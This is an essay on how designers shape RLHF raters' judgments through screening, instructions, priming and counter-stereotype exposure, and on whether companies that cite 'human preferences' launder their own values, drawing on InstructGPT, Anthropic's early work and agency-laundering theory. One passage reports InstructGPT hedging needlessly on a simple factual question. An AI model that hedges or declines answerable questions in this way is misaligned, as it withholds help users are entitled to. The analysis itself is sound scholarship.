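# Whether Shaping Human Raters' Judgments Before Collecting Feedback Launders the Designer's Values

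## How do raters' judgments reach a model, and where can a designer shape them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Companies use it to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. The people who judge, called raters, annotators or labelers, are mostly paid contractors. The designers, meaning the researchers or company in charge, usually prepare raters by writing instructions, showing worked examples and choosing the wording of the question. They may also present material meant to weaken a stereotype. The dispute is over whether this preparation improves the feedback the model learns from or replaces the raters' values with the designers'.

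*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment in which raters chose between pairs of paths that a vehicle had taken across a grid map. All the raters had learned the same scoring rules. Ten of them judged 50 pairs with no further teaching. Ten others first learned to compare paths by regret, meaning how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best moves open to it. They practised with feedback, then judged the same pairs in response to a question worded to match. Judging by regret can give a different answer from counting points, because one path may collect more points in the stretch shown while the other makes better headway towards a large reward further on.

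The trained raters' choices followed regret more closely, and reward functions learned from those choices produced near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the untrained group. The designers trained a third group of ten to add up the displayed points instead. Their choices shifted too, but the reward functions learned from them did comparatively poorly. The paths were the same throughout, and the models differed because of how the designers had trained the raters. The designers had set the game's score themselves, so they could check which group's choices served it, but nobody has such a score for comparing two answers to a question about grief or immigration.

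### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate those answers. The model then produced four to nine answers to each prompt, and a rater ranked them. Each ranking is split into pairs (nine answers give 36), and each pair becomes a record of the prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the one they ranked lower. If several raters judged the same pair, the designer must also decide how to combine their choices, for instance by taking the majority or keeping every vote.

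A second neural network, the reward model, learns from these records to give any answer a single score. In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and about 31,000 for the last stage, where no rater looked at the answers.

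A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, links choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(A) − r(B))

The reward model gives answers A and B to the same prompt the scores r(A) and r(B), and the probability P that a rater picks A over B is logistic(r(A) − r(B)). The logistic function, logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) with e ≈ 2.718, turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes this gap as the logarithm of the odds that a rater will prefer A. To fit the reward model, the designer adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −ln logistic(r(preferred) − r(other)).

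Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 60 choose A. Let d be the gap r(A) − r(B). Fitting r minimises the average loss, −0.6 ln logistic(d) − 0.4 ln logistic(−d), which is smallest when logistic(d) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. If the designer briefs the raters beforehand and only 40 choose A, the fitted gap becomes ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41, and training pushes the language model towards B instead.

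The last stage can magnify such a gap. Designers usually penalise the language model for drifting from its starting point. In the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward for an answer was its score minus 0.05 times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer had become. With a gap of 0.41 in A's favour, a model that maximised this reward exactly would multiply its original odds of producing A over B by e^(0.41/0.05), a factor of more than 3,000. If the gap were reversed, the odds would fall by the same factor. Actual training runs do not reach the exact maximum, but a modest majority among raters can still become a much larger one in the model's answers.

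Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single choice per comparison, so their reward model had to estimate from similar pairs how a wider group of raters would have split. A briefing that changes raters' choices on one kind of request will therefore also tend to change the scores of answers to similar requests, even answers that no rater has read.

The stored records do not include the reason for any choice. A gap of −0.41 looks the same whether the briefing told raters a fact they had lacked, gave them a rule to obey or made them anxious to keep their jobs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project in which people and AI models label data together, criticises current preference data for leaving out the difference that drove the choice. Some choices may have no firm reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged identical answers again after three days, without seeing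 their earlier choices, and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that RLHF nonetheless assumes each rater had a preference and the task captured it. Outsiders can seldom inspect the result either, because companies have rarely released their reward models. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) criticise this practice in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* for hiding how values enter the system.

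### Where the designer can act

The designer first decides which countries, languages and levels of education to recruit raters from, and then often screens candidates with gold labels, which are the designer's own answers to a set of test items, treated as correct. Ouyang and colleagues labelled texts for sensitive content and ranked answers themselves, and looked for candidates who agreed with them about 75% of the time on each task. They also graded candidates' responses to sensitive prompts, and asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt able to spot offensive speech.

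For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave a labelling company instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own, but the raters liked the resulting summaries more than the researchers did. After this disappointment, researchers made agreement with raters a goal in itself, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. Stiennon and colleagues said openly that they wanted summaries that were good by their own judgment, and that they hired raters because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. During paid training, they told raters immediately, for some items, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers.

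By the end, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so these figures don't show that raters agreed with researchers more than researchers agreed with one another. Such agreement measures how well raters have adopted the designer's standard, not whether the standard is good. When the researchers had discussed the comparisons, their own agreement rose to about 95%, so discussion alone can create considerable consensus.

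Screening raters may matter less than it seems, at least for everyday requests. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters without the screening test and did not use their judgments in training. That group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. But only about 1% of the prompts used for the reward model asked for a moral judgment, and about 7% had sensitive content, so the comparison is weak evidence about questions on which people's values differ.

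Once raters are selected, written instructions tell them what to reward. Ouyang and colleagues had raters prioritise helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but reversed that order for the final evaluation. A conscientious rater could therefore rank a full answer to a dangerous request above a refusal under the first instructions and below it under the second, without any change in their own views. Asking for raters' own views also takes an instruction. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected data from 3,603 people in five countries, told raters to follow their individual opinion, and remarked that collectors of "preference" data often have raters apply an outside rubric.

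Worked examples have a similar effect but are less explicit, because raters have to infer the standard from the verdicts. Question wording can matter even when the alternative wordings look equivalent. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, asked some people whether a meal broke a school's food policy and others only whether it had features the policy forbids, such as high sugar content. The answers about features implied 15 to 20 percentage points more violations than the direct judgments did, both for meals and for dogs under an apartment building's pet code. Models trained on the answers about features also found more violations than human judges did.

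Even the layout of the screen affects raters' judgments. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five arrangements of the same task, with the same definitions and the same 3,000 tweets. Raters who saw the questions about hate speech and offensive language together marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech. Raters who judged all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensive language marked 33.5%. The five models trained on the resulting labels made different predictions. Both studies trained classifiers, which sort items into categories, and did not use RLHF, but RLHF uses the same kind of human labels and has no step that would remove such effects.

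A designer can also influence what raters have in mind when they start. Priming draws their attention to an idea or fact without telling them what to answer. For example, raters might read a reminder that many users are over sixty before they compare two pieces of career advice. Counter-stereotype exposure shows people examples that contradict a group stereotype, such as profiles of women who are surgeons, to try to weaken the stereotype's influence on their later judgments.

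Designers continue to prepare raters during the work by answering their questions. Stiennon and colleagues ran a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements with raters by video call. A designer's ruling on a call may never enter the written instructions, which makes it hard to reconstruct later.

Recruitment and screening change who judges, while the other measures change how a given person judges. Some supply information, as in *RLHS* (2025), where the judge sees a simulated outcome of a chatbot's advice before rating it. Others give raters a rule, train them in a skill, direct their attention or change what they stand to gain. For each way of changing how a person judges, the table lists what a changed choice would most plausibly indicate.

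| How the measure works | Examples | What a changed choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | Simulated outcomes of advice; factual replies to queries | The rater knew too little before |
| Giving a rule | Harmlessness ahead of helpfulness; a scoring rubric | The rater is applying the designer's priorities |
| Training a skill | Practice in comparing paths by regret | The rater can now make a comparison that was too hard or unfamiliar |
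| Directing attention | Priming; counter-stereotype exposure; question order | Some consideration weighs more than it did |
| Changing motivation | Dismissal for low agreement; word that the answers will train an AI | The rater has a new reason to answer this way, whatever they think of the outputs |

Most real measures belong in more than one row. When Stiennon and colleagues explained their own choice to a trainee, they taught a skill and conveyed a rule. They also gave the trainee a reason to comply, because continued work depended on agreement. Motivation can also shift without any threat. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would teach a machine overrode their own judgments to instil the norms they wanted it to have. How much any of this matters depends on whether a rater's judgment is meant to copy the designer's, provide evidence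 about some fact, or be a decision the rater is entitled to make. Coyne (2026) separates these three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that AI models now give part of the feedback that people once gave. Yet most providers still rely heavily on RLHF, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a section on crowd workers. Human judgments still matter in safety training, where someone has to say what counts as harmful, and in evaluation, where they are the standard for assessing finished models. Personalisation also depends on them. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people judged when an assistant should use what it remembers about them.

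On one view, preparing raters removes ignorance, misreading and prejudice, so their judgments come closer to what they would endorse on reflection and have a better claim to guide a model. On the opposing view, preparation leads raters to repeat the designer's own values, which are then trained into the model and described as human preferences.

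## What is a rater's judgment supposed to count as?

Suppose a rater marks an answer as harmful and the designer thinks it is harmless. Whether the designer has any reason to defer to the rater depends on why the company asked the rater. Coyne calls the rater's three possible roles extension, evidence and authority.

If raters' judgments count as an extension of the designer's, raters try to answer as the designer would in cases the designer has no time to decide, so a designer who disagrees can overrule them. If their judgments count as evidence, it would be irrational for the designer to ignore them, because raters may know or notice something the designer has missed. Their evidence may concern a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. If their judgments count as authority, raters have standing to decide,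 and their decision gives the designer a reason to act on it even if the designer still thinks it mistaken.

Taking a labelling job doesn't by itself give raters the authority to decide questions such as what counts as harmful. Coyne argues that a group of raters could have that authority if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the company consents to their having it. Even then, their discretion is limited, because a group deciding what counts as harmful must reach a reasonable view of harm and not of something else.

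Coyne draws out what each role means for the practical choices a designer makes:

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to answer as the designer would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Agreement with the designer's gold labels, or among raters | Usually the majority's choice, with disagreement treated as noise |
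| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement among raters | Usually the majority's choice |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement among raters | The share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither gold labels nor agreement among raters | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

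These choices also determine which kinds of shaping are acceptable. A designer who wants extension should give raters rules, worked examples and corrections, because they can't otherwise know what the designer thinks. Even priming is acceptable as a method if it brings their answers closer to the designer's.

When raters' judgments are meant to be evidence about a fact, the designer may inform raters and train their skills, but should not tell them the answer. This is because, by Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne invokes, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided each rater is right more often than not and judges independently. If eleven independent raters are each right 70% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 92% of the time. If a briefing leads all eleven to adopt the answer of a designer who is also right 70% of the time, the majority will be right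 only 70% of the time, even though the vote is unanimous.

A factual briefing can also make raters' answers less reliable evidence of a community's views. Raters who have just read the history of a slur no longer react like members of the public who haven't. Their answers estimate what an informed public would think, which may be a better guide but is a different quantity. Counter-stereotype exposure creates the same problem. Dismissing raters who disagree with the designer is worse, since it removes some of the views the designer set out to measure.

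Designers have the least room to shape raters' judgments if those judgments are supposed to carry authority. Coyne says designers undermine that authority when they select raters for agreeing with them, calibrate raters through worked examples, or override raters who deviate. Designers may still explain what the raters are deciding and how the company will use the result.

### Three projects from 2022

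Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They looked for 75% agreement with researchers when screening candidates, which suits that aim. They treated that figure as a soft cutoff, set another at 6 out of 7 for candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts, and made the final selection subjectively.

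But the sentence Coyne quotes is one of four caveats. Ouyang and colleagues added that they were also aligning the model to the raters, who often disagreed, and to the customers whose prompts they used. They noted that these customers did not represent everyone the model might affect, partly because the waiting list for access had begun with OpenAI employees. They also said they were not claiming that researchers, raters or customers were the right source of preferences. Their statement therefore reads more as an admission about where the model's values came from than as an argument that raters should copy researchers.

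Anthropic's early work looks like the opposite. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote that they mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". The raters chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, because they expected good writers to be good judges. They did not select raters for agreement.

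Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", and Coyne classes their project as one that treats raters' judgments as evidence. They later found that raters and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model, which was trained on the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. This would be expected if individual raters' errors partly cancelled out, though the comparison covered only about 320 items.

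The appendices show a more active designer. Researchers were in daily contact with about 30 selected raters on Slack, where they gave guidance and discussed hard cases. The longer instructions included worked examples. In one, the model quoted a price of $317 for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, which it could not have known, and the researchers commented, "Never reward such behavior!" That warning helps raters spot a falsehood, so it is consistent with treating their judgments as evidence. The researchers also told raters that the AI should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, which settled a question of value before any rater had considered it. Bai and colleagues gave a practical reason for not using gold labels, which was that open-ended conversations made the usual checks hard to apply, and said they expected to find better methods.

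*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) had already divided such projects into prescriptive ones, where the designer defines the terms, and descriptive ones, where raters interpret the terms themselves. It classed Anthropic's work as descriptive. The detailed instructions make that classification, like Coyne's, look too generous. The distinction between the two also doesn't explain why anyone should heed the raters' answers. Raters who decide for themselves what "harmful" means could be supplying evidence of public opinion or exercising authority.

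For authority, Coyne cites a system that makes the choice of raters explicit. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) began with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. They trained a model to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment. The person building the toxicity classifier then specifies the makeup of a jury, twelve people by default, by characteristics such as gender, race or politics. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's vote and reports the result of the median jury.

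Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries of raters. Compared with the dataset's mix of raters, the moderators gave non-White people 2.9 times the representation and non-binary people 31.5 times. Their choices changed 14% of the classifications without anyone briefing the raters or altering their ratings.

Coyne counts jury learning as a case of authority because the result depends on who the raters are. But the jurors never see the new comment, and the builder of the classifier decides which groups sit on the jury and in what proportion. The builder can even use the system to find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Gordon and colleagues accept that the choice is the builder's responsibility, and they defend the method for "a well-intentioned actor". Some of their reasoning also treats raters' judgments as evidence rather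 than authority, since they suggest that LGBTQ+ raters may be better informed about transphobic comments than the general public. By Coyne's own conditions, the authority in jury learning belongs mostly to the builder.

### When the roles conflict

In each of these projects, the designers drew on more than one role. Coyne holds that extension and authority cannot be combined, because raters' authority comes from representing the public independently of the designer's wishes. Everything that makes raters good at extension, from selection for agreement to correction against gold labels, removes that independence. As the case of the disputed answer shows, one judgment cannot serve as both on the same question, because the designer has a reason to comply with a judgment that has authority but no reason not to overrule one that is an extension of the designer's own.

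Coyne allows that raters can serve extension and evidence at once. If a designer's preference about harmfulness is simply to track what the community thinks, the designer should choose raters for their ability to track the community's views. A designer could similarly describe deferring to the public's representatives as extending the designer's own preference that they decide, but extension would then add nothing to authority. A designer who sincerely wants the representatives to decide must choose them at random, leave them uncalibrated and accept results that the designer dislikes.

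Coyne finds it most plausible that a rater's judgment counts partly as evidence and partly as authority. The model is a trial jury, an idea from the philosopher David Estlund. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because jurors are randomly selected.

Coyne says incoherent mixtures fail in three ways. One is self-defeat, where parts of the process work against each other, as when a designer who wants to learn community standards removes raters for disagreeing with the designer. Coyne sees a minor case in Anthropic's Slack channel, where researchers diluted the raters' independent judgment with their own. Coyne sees another in InstructGPT, where Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates' knowledge by asking which groups' sensitivities they could recognise, although the process was otherwise built for extension.

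The charge against InstructGPT is open to question, because Ouyang and colleagues said they wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which looks like the nested kind of mixture that Coyne accepts. The project's agreement test is a better example of self-defeat, since a candidate who recognised an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it.

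Fragmentation occurs when unclear instructions leave raters to guess what role they are meant to play. Some try to match the company's judgment, others report what they think is true, and others decide for themselves, so the reward model learns from a mix of different kinds of judgment. Coyne's example is the InstructGPT instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". The evidence that this instruction caused fragmentation is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues went on to define all three terms at length and rank them, and all 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. But the researchers wrote that version for the final evaluation, not for the data that trained the reward model. After a page of company rules, it also told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from an assistant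 themselves. A rater could find this clear and still switch from the company's standard to their own.

Misattribution occurs when a company publicly describes its raters as independent experts or representatives while keeping the controls that belong to extension. Blame for the model's behaviour then appears to shift to the raters, although the company made most of the decisions. Coyne likens this to laundering responsibility. InstructGPT largely avoids this criticism because Ouyang and colleagues were frank about their own influence. Anthropic's project is more open to it, since someone who read only the introduction would think the raters were almost free to decide for themselves. But Bai and colleagues did include the qualifier "for the most part", and they published excerpts from the instructions that show how they guided the raters.

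### Choosing a role for each question

Coyne recommends that designers choose the role of raters' judgments to suit the question and collect each kind of judgment separately. There is no correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and the company has a legitimate interest in its product's manner, so treating raters' judgments as an extension of the designers' own is suitable. Raters' knowledge of customers may add some evidence. Whether it is offensive to repeat an offensive word from a popular song depends on community standards, so raters' judgments should serve as evidence of people's views. They should serve as evidence of a fact when the question is whether a stated drug dose is right.

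Coyne recommends treating raters' judgments as having authority on political controversies. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne thinks refusing to answer raises a question of democratic legitimacy, on which the public should have binding input.

The prompt in this example raises a factual question if raters are asked whether the answer is accurate, and a political one if they are asked whether the prompt should be answered. In practice, the designer decides which question to ask. Coyne's scheme makes that decision visible but still leaves it to the designer.

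Nor does collecting judgments separately settle how much each should count. If one reward model scores an answer's political acceptability and another its style, the designer must combine them, for instance as

R = w₁ × r(public) + w₂ × r(style)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each score. Suppose a representative panel splits 60 to 40 for answer A over answer B, which gives A a lead of about 0.41. If the company's style score favours B by 0.5 and the weights are equal, B wins. A panel whose vote the company can outweigh in this way is only advising. Coyne acknowledges the problem of weighting and replies that the choice of weights is itself a question for extension, evidence or authority. For a panel with real authority over politics, the company would at least have to keep its own preferences about style from reversing the panel's decisions.

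### Can hired raters have authority?

One objection to the idea that raters have authority is that they answer to the company that recruits, pays and instructs them. Coyne replies that an organisation can create a body with power over itself. Governments, for example, set up independent agencies and then stay out of their decisions. A company could likewise choose the values and the voting rule in advance, let a representative group of raters act as a "mini-legislature", and treat its decisions as binding.

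A company can pay its raters and still treat them like a jury, since the state pays jurors in criminal trials even though it is also the prosecutor. Jurors are protected because the prosecution cannot hand-pick them, dismiss them for a verdict it dislikes or retry the case until it wins. A company's raters usually have none of these protections. They also have no control over what they are asked to judge. InstructGPT's raters could rank only the answers the model had produced, and customers had written about four fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model. Anthropic let some of its raters edit a reply, but this affected less than a tenth of the data from the project's final phase.

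None of the three projects meets Coyne's conditions. For most InstructGPT comparisons, a single rater from a team of about 40 made the judgment, and Coyne denies that a lone rater has any authority. The raters who answered InstructGPT's demographic survey came mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, and about three quarters were under 35. Anthropic's raters from Amazon's crowdwork platform, who supplied about 80% of its data, all lived in the United States. Even a perfectly representative sample of Americans would have no evident claim to decide for users elsewhere, and Coyne does not say which population raters should represent for a model used worldwide.

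A representative sample may explain why the people it represents should accept its decisions, but the company is bound by them only because it consented to be. If it can withdraw at the next release, the raters have influence only as long as the company likes the results. They would come closer to having authority if the company could not easily undo the arrangement. Bai and colleagues made a similar suggestion, that an independent organisation with a governance structure open to more of society could create the data. They contrasted this with private companies that decide "in an opaque manner". So hired raters could have authority in principle, but only if someone other than the company controls their selection and tenure and the company cannot discard their decisions.

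### How far does ownership go?

If raters seldom have authority, a company might conclude that, because it owns the model, extension is the honest default. Companies have a reputational interest, and perhaps a free speech interest, in how their models talk to users. Coyne thinks these interests favour extension fairly strongly for style and helpfulness, and somewhat elsewhere. Extension also keeps responsibility for harm with the company, whereas a company that defers to raters can spread the blame.

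Ownership gives a company permission to make decisions, but it doesn't make those decisions correct. A newspaper's owner may choose the paper's tone and political line, but printing a wrong drug dose doesn't make it right. A company also can't establish what a community finds offensive by consulting its own staff. It may adopt a stricter standard than the community's, but that standard is company policy, and nobody should cite the raters who applied it as evidence of public opinion. On political questions, Coyne worries that extension lets a few unelected people decide for everyone else. That worry is stronger when more people rely on the model and weaker when they can easily switch to another.

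Style is also hard to separate from questions of fact. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward epistemic humility, a readiness to admit uncertainty, which seems like a stylistic choice any company may make. They suspected that this instruction was partly why their model, InstructGPT, hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. If so, a preference about tone led to a misleading answer to a factual question, and owning the model gives the designer no special standing on questions of fact.

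## What would it mean to launder values through raters?

A company is often entitled to give its model the company's own values, so accusing it of laundering has to mean more than that it did so. Money launderers mix illegal cash with the takings of a lawful business so that nobody asks where it came from. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) applies the idea to decisions, arguing that people launder their agency when they hide their responsibility for a result by bringing in another person or process, so that nobody asks them to explain themselves. Coyne draws on this account to compare misattribution to laundering.

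### The chair and the committee

The main example is a university department whose chair wants to end the study of phlogiston, a substance that early chemists believed burning things gave off. The chair has the power to cut the courses but doesn't want to face the specialists' anger. So the chair hands the curriculum to a committee, knowing that its members want the subject gone. When the specialists complain, the chair replies that the committee made the decision.

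Rubel and colleagues derive five conditions from this case. An agent launders its agency when:

1. it is morally responsible for some matter;
2. it ensures that another person, process or body helps to cause what happens in that matter;
3. it ascribes some morally relevant quality to the other party's actions, such as neutrality or reliability, either openly or by implication;
4. it thereby obscures how far it caused the result itself;
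5. it therefore fails to account adequately for events for which it is responsible.

An agent is morally responsible for a result only if it had a duty that covers the matter, helped cause the result, and was able to act deliberately and find out the relevant facts. Such an agent owes others an explanation of what it intended and why. Abolishing phlogiston studies may have been a good decision, but the specialists who ask about it hear only how a committee reached it and never learn the chair's own reasons.

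The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. Suppose nearly everyone in the department wants to abolish phlogiston studies, so any committee would vote to do so. The chair agrees and foresees the result, but appoints a committee out of a commitment to running the department democratically. Rubel and colleagues say this chair isn't laundering, because the chair only has to explain appointing the committee, and can do so honestly.

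A company that recruits raters at random and correctly expects them to agree with it is like the democratic chair. It is like the original chair if it recruits known opponents of gambling and then cites their verdict on betting advice as what people prefer. Priming goes further than either chair did, because the company changes what raters will say after choosing them. The original chair only picked people for opinions they already held.

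### Two companies that prime raters identically

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have raters compare two answers to people who want help with sports bets. One gives tips, and the other suggests setting a spending limit first. Without preparation, 60% of raters prefer the tips. Both companies want their models to discourage gambling, so they first have raters read the same paragraph about families ruined by gambling debts. After reading it, 40% prefer the tips, and both models learn to suggest limits. Alder publishes the paragraph and both percentages, and says it wanted its model to discourage gambling. Birch reports only that "human raters preferred" the cautious answers.

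Both companies meet the first two conditions. They build and sell the models, they know what the paragraph does, and they use raters' choices to train the reward model. The third condition probably holds for both too, because any company that trains on raters' choices implies that those choices are worth something. But Birch implies more than Alder, because its readers will assume that the raters answered from opinions they already had.

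The companies differ on the fourth and fifth conditions. Alder's readers can see that the paragraph swayed 20% of the raters, while Birch's readers will credit the whole result to the raters. If a user asks why the model keeps mentioning spending limits, Alder can answer that it wanted to discourage betting. Birch would answer that people preferred it that way, which leaves out Birch's own reason and the step that produced the preference.

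Rubel and colleagues make a similar distinction between two methods Uber used to keep its drivers on the road. The app reminded drivers how close they were to an earnings goal, and a spokesperson openly described this as an incentive to drive. The app also predicted periods of "surge" pricing, but drivers who responded increased the supply of cars, which could make the higher fares disappear. Uber's chief executive at the time said that the market was setting the price. Rubel and colleagues count only the surge predictions as laundering, because Uber designed the system and then attributed its results to the market.

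Birch could make its claim sound stronger without making it more informative. Houston's school district dismissed teachers based on software that estimated each teacher's effect on test scores, and defended the software as a reliable measure of students' progress. Rubel and colleagues object that a student's progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it. Birch would be making the same kind of substitution if it announced that its raters agreed with one another 80% of the time, since they had all read the same paragraph.

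Alder isn't laundering, but it may still be imposing its values on people. Its users didn't choose a model that cautions them about betting, and those who gamble modestly for fun may find it patronising. Publishing its reasons lets these users dispute them but not change the model. Disclosure also doesn't show that the reasons are good. Partial disclosure could leave Alder open to the charge of laundering. If it published the paragraph but not the percentages, nobody could tell whether the text had changed the judgments of one rater in a hundred or one in five, and the fourth condition covers how much the company caused as well as whether it was involved.

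### Intent, and some neighbouring ideas

Rubel and colleagues think their definition allows a company to launder by accident, but they leave open how much that would matter morally. Their discussion of Facebook suggests part of an answer. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target anti-Semitic users and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook said it had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues reply that Facebook laundered whatever responsibility it had, the extent of which depends on what it could reasonably have found out. By that standard, a company can't excuse itself by saying it never checked what its priming did, since it could have had some raters judge the same answers without the priming paragraph. Accidental laundering could easily happen in a large company, where the people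 who write briefings may never talk to the people who write announcements.

Laundering overlaps with "bias laundering" and "masking". The first term comes from a 2016 talk in which Maciej Cegłowski described machine learning as "money laundering for bias". An algorithm trained on records of prejudiced policing, for example, may look neutral because it is mathematical. Rubel and colleagues treat this as one kind of agency laundering, but laundering need not involve prejudice or an algorithm, as the committee example shows. Masking, a term Rubel and colleagues take from Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, means deliberately using an algorithm to hide discrimination. Birch isn't discriminating against anyone, so it could be laundering without masking.

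A "responsibility gap", in Andreas Matthias's sense, arises when a learning machine behaves in ways nobody could foresee or control, so that nobody is responsible for the harm. Rubel and colleagues don't settle whether such gaps exist, but they point out that claiming there is one can itself be a way of laundering. Birch knew which way its paragraph would push the raters' choices. It might still say that nobody can predict what a reward model will learn from thousands of choices, and that may be true of particular answers.

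People can be used for laundering, just as machines can. In *The Responsibilities of Agents*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) discuss automated systems that keep a person "in the loop" but give that person too little time or training to decide well. When something goes wrong, the person may take the blame for a failure of the whole system. Raters are in a similar position when a company responds to a complaint about its model by pointing to their choices, because they chose neither the briefing nor the answers they judged. Rubel, Castro and Pham also describe "preemptive laundering", which means setting up a system expressly to avoid answering for its results.

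### Three separate complaints

People who say that a designer launders its values through raters may be objecting that the values are the designer's, that the designer hid its influence from the raters, or that the designer hid it from the public. Each complaint can be true when the others are false.

| Case | Are the values the designer's? | Is the influence hidden from raters? | Is it hidden from the public? |
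|---|---|---|---|
| Alder tells raters why they are reading the gambling paragraph, and publishes everything | Yes | No | No |
| Raters say they don't want gender to affect their ratings. The designer shows them counter-stereotype examples without explaining why, and later publishes the method | No | Yes | No |
| Raters learn the lethal dose of a drug before comparing medical answers, and know why. The company's report leaves this out | No | No | Yes |

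The second case is less clear than it appears in the table, because the designer still chose which of the raters' own standards to help them meet.

The complaints come from different people and call for different remedies. Users and others affected by the model can complain that the values are the designer's, which the designer could remedy by giving them some say. Raters can complain that the designer influenced them without telling them. The designer could explain the exercise to them, although that may change its effect. Whether hidden influence wrongs raters at all is a question for the ethics of nudging. The public can complain that it was never told about the influence, and publishing that information would resolve this complaint but not the other two.

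By Rubel and colleagues' definition, only concealment from the public counts as laundering, and it can count even when the company has done nothing else wrong. The company that left out the drug briefing could have reported it without embarrassment, but because it didn't, its readers would misunderstand why the raters chose as they did.

The complaints can also affect one another. Critics, including some drivers, called Uber's goal reminders manipulative. Rubel and colleagues reply that even if the reminders were manipulative, manipulation is a different wrong from laundering. But they accept that if a technique weakened drivers' wills so much that the decision to drive was no longer their own, the company would be causing far more than it appeared to. Similarly, if a text upset raters so much that almost none of them could choose the betting tips after reading it, a note that "raters read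 a short text first" would understate the company's part in their choices.

### Goodin's case for laundering preferences

In *Laundering preferences*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (1995) uses "launder" approvingly, to mean removing objectionable preferences before they count in a collective decision. His proposal addresses an old problem for utilitarianism, the view that a society should do whatever most benefits everyone taken together. If benefit means getting what one wants, a sadist's wishes count alongside a hungry person's.

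Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority finds even the presence of a small minority disagreeable. Suppose expelling the minority would please each prejudiced citizen by 1 unit and harm each victim by 1,000. Expulsion then increases total welfare if there are more than 1,000 prejudiced citizens per victim. The utilitarian R. M. Hare replied that real hatred is never intense enough to produce such results. Chang answers that it needn't be intense if there are enough haters. Similarly, if most raters dislike a minority, a reward model fitted to their choices may give higher scores to answers that demean it.

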